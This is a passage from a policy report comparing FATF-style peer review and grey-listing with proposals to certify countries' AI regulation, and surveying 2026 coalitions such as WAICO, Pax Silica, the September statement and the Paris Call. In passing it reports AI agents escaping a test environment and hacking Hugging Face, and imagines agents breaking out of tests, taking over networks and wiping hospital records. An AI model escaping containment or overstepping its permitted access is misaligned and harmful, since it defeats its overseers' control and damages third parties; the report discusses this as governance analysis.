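The Task Force's members, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, decide the rules by consensus. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa or MONEYVAL, which is part of the Council of Europe. These bodies commit their members to the same rules and review each member by the same method. Kenya belongs to the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, so it has the core group's duties but no vote of its own on the rules. Supporting countries in the Hiroshima AI Process have neither the core group's duties nor a vote on the rules.

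The Financial Action Task Force sets its standards in 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding. It asks countries to make money laundering a crime, require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, find out who really owns companies, freeze terrorists' assets and help foreign investigators.

For a review, a team of outside experts reads the country's laws, then visits to question supervisors, police, prosecutors and banks. The country can dispute the draft report, and members debate it in a plenary meeting before publication. The team grades the country's written rules on each recommendation, and separately grades eleven results, such as whether the country convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits. A country can get a good grade for its law on company ownership but a bad grade for results because nobody enforces that law. None of the AI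 arrangements described so far grades governments on results.

### The grey list and the black list

A country with poor grades usually gets at least a year to improve. If it doesn't, the Task Force may put it on the grey list, and its government commits to an action plan with deadlines. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the list on 30 October and that none were added. That leaves 18, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. The black list, for the most serious cases, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

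The lists require less of banks than their reputation suggests. The Task Force calls for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings, only against Iran and North Korea. It asks banks to make extra checks on business with Myanmar in proportion to the risk. It does not ask for extra checks on every customer connected with a grey-listed country, and American banks' legal duties come from American law. Any financial penalty for being on the grey list therefore comes mostly from banks and investors who choose to be careful.

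### Two countries that got off the list

South Africa's membership of the Task Force did not protect it from a poor assessment. Assessors visited in late 2019, and the Task Force published their report in October 2021. The country fell short on 20 of the 40 recommendations and got one of the two lowest grades on each of the eleven outcomes assessed.

South Africa's parliament responded with two laws in December 2022. One amended five existing laws, on trusts, non-profit organisations, companies, financial intelligence and financial regulation, largely so that the authorities could find out who really owned a company or trust. The other updated the law on terrorism. The Task Force still listed the country on 24 February 2023, with a plan of 22 actions. Many of these involved using the laws, for example by investigating more cases of complex money laundering. The Task Force removed South Africa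 from the list on 24 October 2025, after reviewers visited to check.

South Africa passed the laws 14 months after the report, then took almost three more years to convince the Task Force that its institutions were using them. If the Task Force had assessed only written rules, South Africa might have finished in 2022.

Côte d'Ivoire is a wider member, through GIABA. The Task Force put it on its grey list on 25 October 2024, found on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and removed it on 30 October after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The government had strengthened its supervision of banks, given investigators better access to company ownership information, and increased the number of investigations and prosecutions. In this case, the standard went well beyond a written rule and changed institutions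 and practice.

Removal from the list does not prove that a country has solved the problem. After Türkiye came off the list in 2024, the Washington Examiner's *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024) pointed to the Turkish government's alleged support for Hamas and argued that a country can satisfy the reviewers without seriously enforcing its rules.

### How much does a listing cost?

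Many officials believe that a listing drives money away. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, explains how this could lead governments to adopt a rule. Banks treat a listing as information about risk and move business elsewhere, which gives the listed country's government a reason to change its laws. She found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. In her data for 2010 to 2015, listing was also associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities (what banks owe across borders).

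In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) considered the evidence for financial harm mixed at best. They later reran Morse's banking analysis, in which gaps in the economic data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, and another 88 that the Task Force had never listed, the estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant. To include them all, they had to drop controls such as inflation and growth, but they also found no significant fall when they filled the gaps with statistical estimates instead. They did not find that listing reduced foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either.

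They think banks have better information than the lists. A bank may have to consult dozens of lists, some of them conflicting, and can also buy a risk profile of an individual client. A listing gives a bank little information about whether a particular cocoa exporter in Abidjan is honest.

Other studies do find that grey-listing reduces capital inflows. A 2021 IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to compare 89 emerging and developing economies, and estimated an average reduction of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when comparing inflows just before and just after the Task Force announces its decisions. Inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list.

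Comparing the periods before and after an announcement is a good way to rule out slow changes in a country's economy. It is less good at separating the effect of the listing from that of other events at the time, and it may miss investors who expected the listing and left earlier. Together, the studies suggest that listing costs some countries money, but how much is quite uncertain.

Governments may change their laws to avoid a listing even if it would do them little harm, as long as they expect it to do a lot. One official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the threat of a listing was like a gun to the head. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this belief a "rational myth". A new AI organisation could not count on this belief, because it would start without a reputation for harmful listings, so it would need a penalty that governments could see working.

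### Laws and results

The Task Force's own figures show a large gap between laws and results. In a 2022 report on its record, it said 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed got low or moderate grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering. Only 9% were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies.

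The gap is worst in the poorest countries. Giles Thomson, the Task Force's president, said in October 2026 that 84% of the results assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest grade, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members agreed to adapt reviews of countries with little capacity to focus on the most useful reforms. This moves towards a two-speed standard, although the recommendations stay the same for every country.

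Sharman offered an explanation for the gap in a 2008 article on developing countries. He argued that most of them adopted these rules because of pressure, imitation and competition for a good reputation, and that evidence of the rules' effectiveness played little part. A small state with hardly any financial crime could still gain from having the same law as everybody else. A government that adopts a law mainly to reassure foreign banks has less reason to pay for investigators than to pass the law.

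He and two colleagues, Findley and Nielson, later tested whether firms followed the rules. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Almost half of the replies did not ask for the identity documents that the rules require. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

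The Task Force has never put the United States, a member of its core group, on the grey list, although its 2016 review gave the country its lowest grade on the transparency of company ownership. Congress then created a register of company owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. The Task Force adopted a new review of the United States in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December.

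Countries with powerful allies are listed too. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, notes that at least 18 American allies have been on the grey list. But poor countries have been over-represented. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) found that more than half of the grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, though it thought the pattern was changing. After the October 2026 removals, the region accounts for four of the 18 countries on the grey list.

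### A proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization to judge how well each country regulates its AI developers. They exclude AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, which they think would be slower to regulate. Their scheme would work like this:

1. *Agree on a standard.* The organisation would set minimum rules with national regulators and companies. For example, a country might have to license models trained with more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
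2. *Certify the country.* Assessors would check that its laws meet the standard and that its regulator can enforce them, much as the Task Force grades results. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it, though it would still have to impose any penalties itself.
3. *Restrict trade.* Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to export the inputs that developers need.
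4. *Make the restrictions compulsory.* In the stronger version, a country would have to write the restrictions into its own law to get a certificate.

The fourth step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. A government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and goodwill, so each would rather another did it. If every certified country has already put the ban into law, the ban takes effect by default. Harack (2024) points out in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing it. He adds that the scheme has the advantage of not needing a treaty.

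The paper cites the Task Force as a model, but the penalty it proposes is harsher than the grey list, which bans nothing. The penalty is closer to the one used in civil aviation, another of the paper's models. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

#### Why a country would join

Joining makes sense if exclusion would cost a country more than meeting the standard. In an invented example, a country earns $1 billion a year from selling AI products abroad, and a licensing system that the organisation would accept costs $300 million a year. The country should join if certified countries buy 60% of those exports, because staying out would cost it $600 million a year, but not if they buy only 20%, because staying out would then cost $200 million.

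The scheme therefore depends on which countries start it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin and use their trade policies to give other countries a reason to join.

It can also work in reverse. Suppose the certified group buys 60% of the country's exports, and a member that accounts for 40 of those 60 percentage points leaves. Exclusion now costs the country only $200 million, so it has a reason to leave too, which lowers the cost of exclusion for the next country. Trager and colleagues expect that the departure of a key market could set off such a cascade, after which the agreement would survive only in its weaker form, if at all.

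### Where the comparison with banking fails

A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars to a supplier in Texas usually needs a correspondent bank, which holds an account for it and makes the payment. The correspondent can ask questions, charge more or close the account. The Ivorian bank needs this service for every dollar payment, so its government has a continuing reason to keep foreign banks satisfied.

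An AI developer in an uncertified country may need foreign help only once. Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one can copy the file and run it without its maker's permission. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, and that determined states can steal models. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls would have to adapt. Certified countries could also require their developers to protect models from theft, which would help with future models but would not recover one that had already leaked.

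The import ban has a similar problem, because a customs officer can see a chatbot on a car's dashboard but can't see that engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital files to show their origin, which could work for an AI product sold online but much less well for a brake pad. In practice the ban would probably apply to AI products and services with a named supplier, which still covers a lot of trade.

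#### If the leading countries refuse

The Task Force began with the governments that controlled the largest financial centres. An AI organisation would need the United States and China, or at least one of them, and each might refuse to give foreign reviewers access to its most valuable companies. Reviewing an AI regulator might reveal how a company trains its models, while reviewing a bank supervisor doesn't usually reveal anything a rival country could use to improve its own banks.

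Trager and colleagues expect some states to use monitoring to learn about rivals' companies, and much of their design is a response to this. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so the international organisation would assess the American regulator, for example, without entering OpenAI's offices. The most advanced countries could have reserved seats on the board, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical finding behind it, though Trager and colleagues admit that other countries might find this less convincing.

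These measures would reduce the risk to secrets, but they don't give a leading country a strong reason to accept a bad grade. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other members would have to stop buying American AI products, which would hurt many of them more than it hurt American companies. Members would be tempted to lower the standard or overlook the failure. The Task Force's treatment of American company ownership suggests this could happen even with a much milder penalty.

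The Task Force shows that rivals can belong to the same body, since both China and the United States are members. But its suspension of Russia in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, still in force at the meeting that FATF (2025) describes, shows the limits. As an alternative, Trager and colleagues suggest a smaller club of aligned countries, which would be quicker to set up and better at sharing secrets. They concede that countries outside the club would see its rules as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them. They would also accept a mixture, with some standards for all countries and stricter ones for club members.

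#### If one failure is enough

The harm from money laundering adds up country by country, so the Task Force can tolerate a country with weak controls for years while the country works through a plan. The system kept working during the four years between South Africa's published review and its removal from the list.

That pace would be dangerous if a country's regulator were failing to stop a developer from building a model it could not control. Frontier developers release new models within months of each other, so the organisation would need a way to act within weeks on a single serious failure, alongside its slower reviews of whole countries. The proposal does call for standards to change quickly, but certifying a country means judging its institutions, and even a good institution can miss something.

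Peer review could still be useful to AI regulators without the trade ban. Members of the testing network could visit one another's institutes, check whether each has the staff, computing power and access to models it needs, and publish grades. This would cost little and reveal no company's methods. It would be slow to influence a government that didn't care about its reputation, but the Task Force relied on peer review for about a decade before it first published a list.

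### Later variants

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) keeps the idea of certification but changes the penalty. An International AI Agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes and certify each country's rules for frontier AI. A country without a certificate could not import advanced chips, which are harder to copy than software. Belfield says this makes sense only while the best models need enormous amounts of computing power in one place. If developers learned to do much more with fewer chips, or to spread training over many small sites, the threat of an import ban would be much less effective.

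*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews Trager's proposal and others, and finds that they differ widely in which models they would cover. Their thresholds range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ computing operations, a factor of 10,000, and Trager's is $10^{24}$. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as much computing as Trager's threshold. Under most of these proposals, the thresholds would be revised regularly, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing.

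Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that puts more weight on checking the developers themselves. Above a threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer makes decisions. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk were unacceptable. These audits would catch a dangerous model in a well-regulated country, which could go unnoticed if only the country were certified. Governments would have to give the institutes a power the present network lacks, over companies that some of those governments want to promote.

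The institutes would also need better tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by Britain's institute that its evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

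## The coalitions of 2026: the Shanghai organisation, Pax Silica and the Paris Call

No coalition that governments formed or enlarged in 2026 has the power to order a developer to pause, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed, or to shut a badly regulated country out of a market. Governments mostly agreed on principles and put off deciding how to apply them.

The three coalitions chose their partners in very different ways, though. China offered a treaty open to any state that wanted to sign. The United States gathered countries that matter to the supply of chips and data centres. Finland, Norway and France started with whoever was willing and went ahead without the United States or China.

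### The Shanghai organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance. The Russian news site 360.ru lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa among the first signatories.

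Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37. On 9 November, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members, so one more must have signed at another time. Countries that signed late also count as founders. None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the EU.

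China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, and the foreign ministry says China was the first to do so. Russia's government then accepted it by decree. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date when both the decree and the agreement take effect. One of these dates may be a mistake, so it is unclear whether the organisation legally exists yet.

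Russia's foreign ministry has published the text, according to Klerk.ru, and Kazakhstan released a draft for public comment before the signing. Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the draft covered governance, standardisation and safe development, for civilian AI only. But the official summaries describe aims and don't explain how members vote, whether existing members must approve a newcomer, or whether anyone has to adopt what the organisation agrees.

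Those voting rules will decide who the core group is. If 38 members have equal votes and a majority is enough, developing countries could outvote China and Russia together, and would have more say over AI standards than in almost any other arrangement. If decisions need consensus, China could block anything it disliked. China is in a strong position either way, because it is the host, keeps the treaty's records and has promised to pay for much of the work.

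The organisation's role in standards is just as undefined. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among the main functions, along with making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Harmonising could mean recommending a few existing ISO documents or writing a test that every member must use. Kazakhstan's AI ministry expected no negative legal or economic consequences from joining, which suggests it did not foresee heavy duties.

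#### What members get

China mostly offers members practical help. Xi Jinping said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. None of the other 2026 coalitions has promised its poorer members anything as concrete.

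*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, presents three experts' conflicting views of what this amounts to. Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO seems to be mostly a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group, worries that China will use it to make state control of information look normal. In his view, a body like this gains influence by convening governments, training officials and setting technical standards.

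Both could be right. Officials still learn from relabelled training, and those who learn to assess a model with one set of tests will probably use the same tests at home. The Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest seems to have spread the approach of its treaty partly in this way, including to countries that never joined it.

Whether the courses and projects spread safety depends on what they contain. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing. A good early sign would be a requirement that models pass a safety test before being used in any of the 5,000 projects.

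The third expert, the economist Alicia García Herrero, points to a commercial weakness. Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their best models, which makes it hard to charge much for using those models. She doesn't discuss safety, but companies with thin profits may have less to spend on testing.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the US State Department's coalition for securing the materials, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. It began in December 2025 with eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). By the following summer it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. India and Brazil were absent at the launch, but India has since joined Pax Silica and Brazil has joined WAICO.

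Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments needed something more agile than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The same article reports that the coalition had so far produced only statements of principle.

On 15 November, ten members tried to go further by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*. The Turkish outlet Anews adds the European Commission to the list.

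The signatories agreed to protect technologies whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" would help an enemy's army or spies. They also want to depend less on any single supplier. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to the participants' "respective policies", so each government would mostly rely on its own export controls and investment rules. Five working groups are to follow, on:

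- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security;
- security and resilience.

(The declaration uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

#### Secure supply and safe models

The United Arab Emirates has now promised to work on supply-chain security, which, for a data centre there that runs an American model, includes keeping thieves from copying the model or smugglers from diverting the chips. Finding out whether a paying customer could use the model to attack a hospital is a matter of AI safety, which is not the stated subject of any of the five groups.

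Better security helps safety, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. The fifth working group could also take up model testing if its members wanted to.

However, 35 governments signed an earlier Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory could still require companies to test their most dangerous models, but that would go against the spirit of the statement.

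Of the 2026 coalitions, Pax Silica probably has the most power to enforce a safety standard, but it asks for the least, which is a missed opportunity for safety. Belfield wanted to deny advanced chips to countries with poor AI rules, and Pax Silica contains many of the countries that design those chips, make them or build the machines for making them. Its members could make large orders conditional on safety testing. So far the United States has used its chip controls mainly against China, and it tightened them again the day after the San Francisco signing.

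Bean reports that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is better placed than other groups of its kind. A person familiar with the San Francisco text told Korea JoongAng Daily that it does not single out China. Helberg has been plainer about the aim of the wider effort, saying in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems must be "the global default".

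### The statement of 21 September

The other two initiatives are much more directly about safety. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a joint statement on frontier AI on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. It followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

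Reports differ on the number of signatories. The Independent Singapore's headline, *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*, implies 22. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 21: the EU, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still sign.

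The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

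This is the year's most ambitious text on frontier AI, but its use of the word "mandatory" is odd. A company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors, and only a law can make it lastingly mandatory for the company itself. The leaders who signed the text run governments that could propose such laws, but they did not promise to do so. This matters less for the EU and its member states, because the AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them.

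The thresholds are the more original idea. If a meeting started automatically when a model could, say, carry out a major cyberattack without help, governments would have less room to postpone a decision. But somebody has to define the ability and measure it first, and the testing network has so far agreed only on methods of measurement.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies. The Canadian technology site BetaKit lists Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies, and Global News also lists Microsoft. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

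Japan's position is less clear. Global News lists it among the first governments to endorse the call, but BetaKit's list of six does not include it. Neither outlet names Britain. The call remains open to new signatories.

The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of serious problems and to shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Companies and governments also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a common format, so readers can compare models. That would address the main complaint about company reports under the G7 code. Governments said they should develop laws that give companies certainty and protect citizens after large-scale damage.

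Having companies sign alongside states meant that OpenAI and Anthropic could accept these terms without waiting for Washington, which is an advantage. But it also means that the companies most willing to accept the terms sign first. All five companies named above had already signed the EU's code of practice, which in most cases requires independent evaluation of the riskiest models, so only the warnings, the shutdowns and the public collection are new to them.

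The shutdown promise also has a technical limit, since a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. Mistral has released several of its models for download.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris Call. But he said that voluntary standards in the AI industry had failed before, and that these would fail too without regulators and staff to follow up. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

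### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China, the two governments missing from both texts, announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents after Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail.

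Donald Trump immediately set narrow limits on this. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI to China while the United States was ahead. His position makes even an incident channel awkward to use. Suppose an American model breaks out of a test and takes over a network. A warning detailed enough to help China defend itself would also reveal what the model can do. Both governments may therefore send short, late messages, and only when the damage is already visible.

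Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The account of what they said about safeguards comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions of the agreement. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

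A drone that picks its own target in a small border clash would break the first promise but might not break the second. Both would be hard to check, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a person or a machine approved a strike. Neither covers the civilian models that the September and Paris signatories are worried about. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

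The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has encouraged nearly all of these efforts. He attended the WAICO signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also welcomed the September statement. In Barbados on 23 November, he made the only one of the year's proposals with a date for a finished result. He called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

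### Who would keep each promise

| Initiative | Main promise or request | Who would carry it out | By when | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Harmonise standards, train officials | The organisation and its members, with Chinese money | No date announced | Nobody named |
| San Francisco Declaration | Protect sensitive technology | Each government, under its own laws | No date announced | Nobody named |
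| September statement | Testing before release | Companies | No date | Independent evaluators |
| September statement | Explore a new institution | UN members | No date | The institution, once it existed |
| Paris Call | Some outside testing, early warnings, shutdowns | The ten companies | No date | Outside testers, in some cases |
| US–China channel | Exchange word of AI incidents | The two governments | Dialogue planned for November 2026 | Nobody outside |
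| Guterres's call | A global framework on AI risks | All states | About November 2027 | Independent oversight, not yet designed |

Several of these initiatives deal with incidents, but they aren't yet coordinated. Suppose an AI agent from an American company that signed the Paris Call escaped a test and wiped records at a hospital in Nairobi. The company has promised early warnings, but Kenya has not signed the call, so France and Canada might hear first. The United States could tell China through the new channel, and China could choose to tell Kenya, a fellow member of WAICO. Kenya did sign the September statement, whose supporters want shared reporting of serious incidents, but no such system exists yet.

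Governments could send a common incident form through any of these routes, listing what the system did, which version it was, who is affected and how to stop it. This would be one of the easier standards to spread because governments would not first have to agree on how strictly to regulate AI.

### Will rival cores split the standards?

Washington and Beijing each want their technology to become the global default. Beijing presents its cheap open models as a public good, and Washington argues that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If each core group also wrote its own tests, a Malaysian developer wanting to sell to both sides would have to pass both sets.

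In an invented example, two unrelated tests at $200,000 each cost a developer $400,000. If 70% of the work is the same and each side accepts the other's results for that part, the developer pays for one full test and 30% of the other, or $260,000. Most of the waste comes from refusing to recognise shared work, so two standards need not do much damage as long as somebody keeps track of where they agree.

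Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica seems to have issued standards for AI models, so it is too early to find a split in the standards themselves. Chinese and American experts still write AI standards in the same ISO/IEC committee. Among WAICO's founders, Brazil has an AI bill that resembles the EU's AI Act, and Serbia and Georgia would have to adopt the Act to join the EU, whatever WAICO recommends. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the one in Shanghai.

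Blablová thinks a split could also happen less visibly, because norms may spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. A health ministry in Zambia that downloads an open Chinese model can inspect it, retrain it and set its own safeguards, so its staff would need to learn how to test their version. If the ministry rents a closed American model instead, the developer sets the safeguards and can change them overnight, so the staff would need to learn how to question a supplier. After ten years, two groups of countries could have different ideas of what testing means, even though no committee decided they should.

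The rivalry could also do some good, because a government with offers from both sides can ask each for test results in the country's own language and compare them. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found this kind of upward competition in investment treaties. It only works here if governments can tell a good test result from a bad one.

### Countries that belong to several groups

The groups share more members than talk of blocs suggests. The table shows every government in at least two of them. For Pax Silica, it uses the members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a few fewer than Bean counted.

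| | WAICO | Pax Silica | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland, Netherlands, Norway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, EU, Germany, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya, South Africa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Canada | No | No | Yes | Yes |

By these lists, at least 67 countries are in one or more of the groups, and well over 100 UN members are in none. The September statement is the best common ground, since every government in the table signed it. Kazakhstan is the only one in both the Chinese and the American groups.

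Kazakhstan's record also shows how little a signature can mean. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed its accession to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). He signed the statement in favour of light regulation on the same occasion. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and in September Kazakhstan joined the call for mandatory testing. These commitments don't strictly contradict one another, and a country between Russia and China has good reasons to stay friendly with everyone. But counting Kazakhstan as three separate successes for diffusion would be a mistake.

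A country that belongs to two groups can carry a testing method from one to the other only if it has people who can run the tests and somewhere to teach them to others. Of the 37 named WAICO signatories, only Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes. Staff at Kenya's institute could show other WAICO members how to check an automatic grader in a local language, and WAICO might be able to provide the computing power that the institute apparently lacks.

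Singapore is in only two of the four groups, fewer than Kazakhstan and the three European states in the table, but it may still connect the groups better than they do. Seven other members of ASEAN have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore meets them regularly through ASEAN, whether or not it joins WAICO. Its mappings between testing frameworks are also the kind of work that cuts a bill from $400,000 to $260,000.

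### Does anything bind without Washington and Beijing?

Many people dismiss the 2026 coalitions as talk because of who has not signed, and this is close to the truth. No signatory of the September statement or the Paris Call faces a penalty for ignoring it, and most of the companies that could build the most dangerous models are American or Chinese.

That claim is too broad as a general rule. The EU has been able to fine American developers since August, which required a large market but not China's consent. South Korea's law also applies to foreign companies. Four of the six states that signed the Paris Call could make much of it binding through European law, because Finland, France and the Netherlands are in the EU and Norway is due to adopt the AI Act through its agreement with the bloc.

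How much the United States and China matter depends on the danger. Smaller states can reduce fraud by AI agents at home whatever those two countries do, but Norway's caution doesn't offset a superpower letting a developer lose control of a model. An agreement between the two would do more against that danger than another fifty signatures on the Paris Call.

Smaller states can still prepare for such an agreement. If the two powers ever want limits, they will need tests that both trust, and adopting methods that others have already tried will be quicker than inventing them during a crisis. Guterres's deadline leaves about a year. Since Trump has ruled out slowing down, a framework that included the United States by November 2027 would probably have to begin with measures that don't slow anyone down, such as the incident form.

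## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. Certification has two rows, one for each of its systems. The last column gives the furthest stage of diffusion for which there is good evidence.

| | Who writes | How others join | What members get that outsiders don't | Who checks | Help for wider members | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Ten members, mostly from American, British and Singaporean drafts | No set procedure | A part in joint tests and drafting | Nobody, though members rerun one another's tests | No wider members; guides and software are free to all | Changed practice, among members' own testers |
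| Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 | By declaring support | Invitations to meetings | The OECD, for completeness only | Workshops and toolkits | Endorsement |
| Council of Europe treaty | 46 member states, with the EU and the United States dominant | Signature and ratification, or invitation | A seat at the Conference, once the treaty is in force | National bodies, then the Conference | An assessment method | Endorsement, with a Swiss law in draft |
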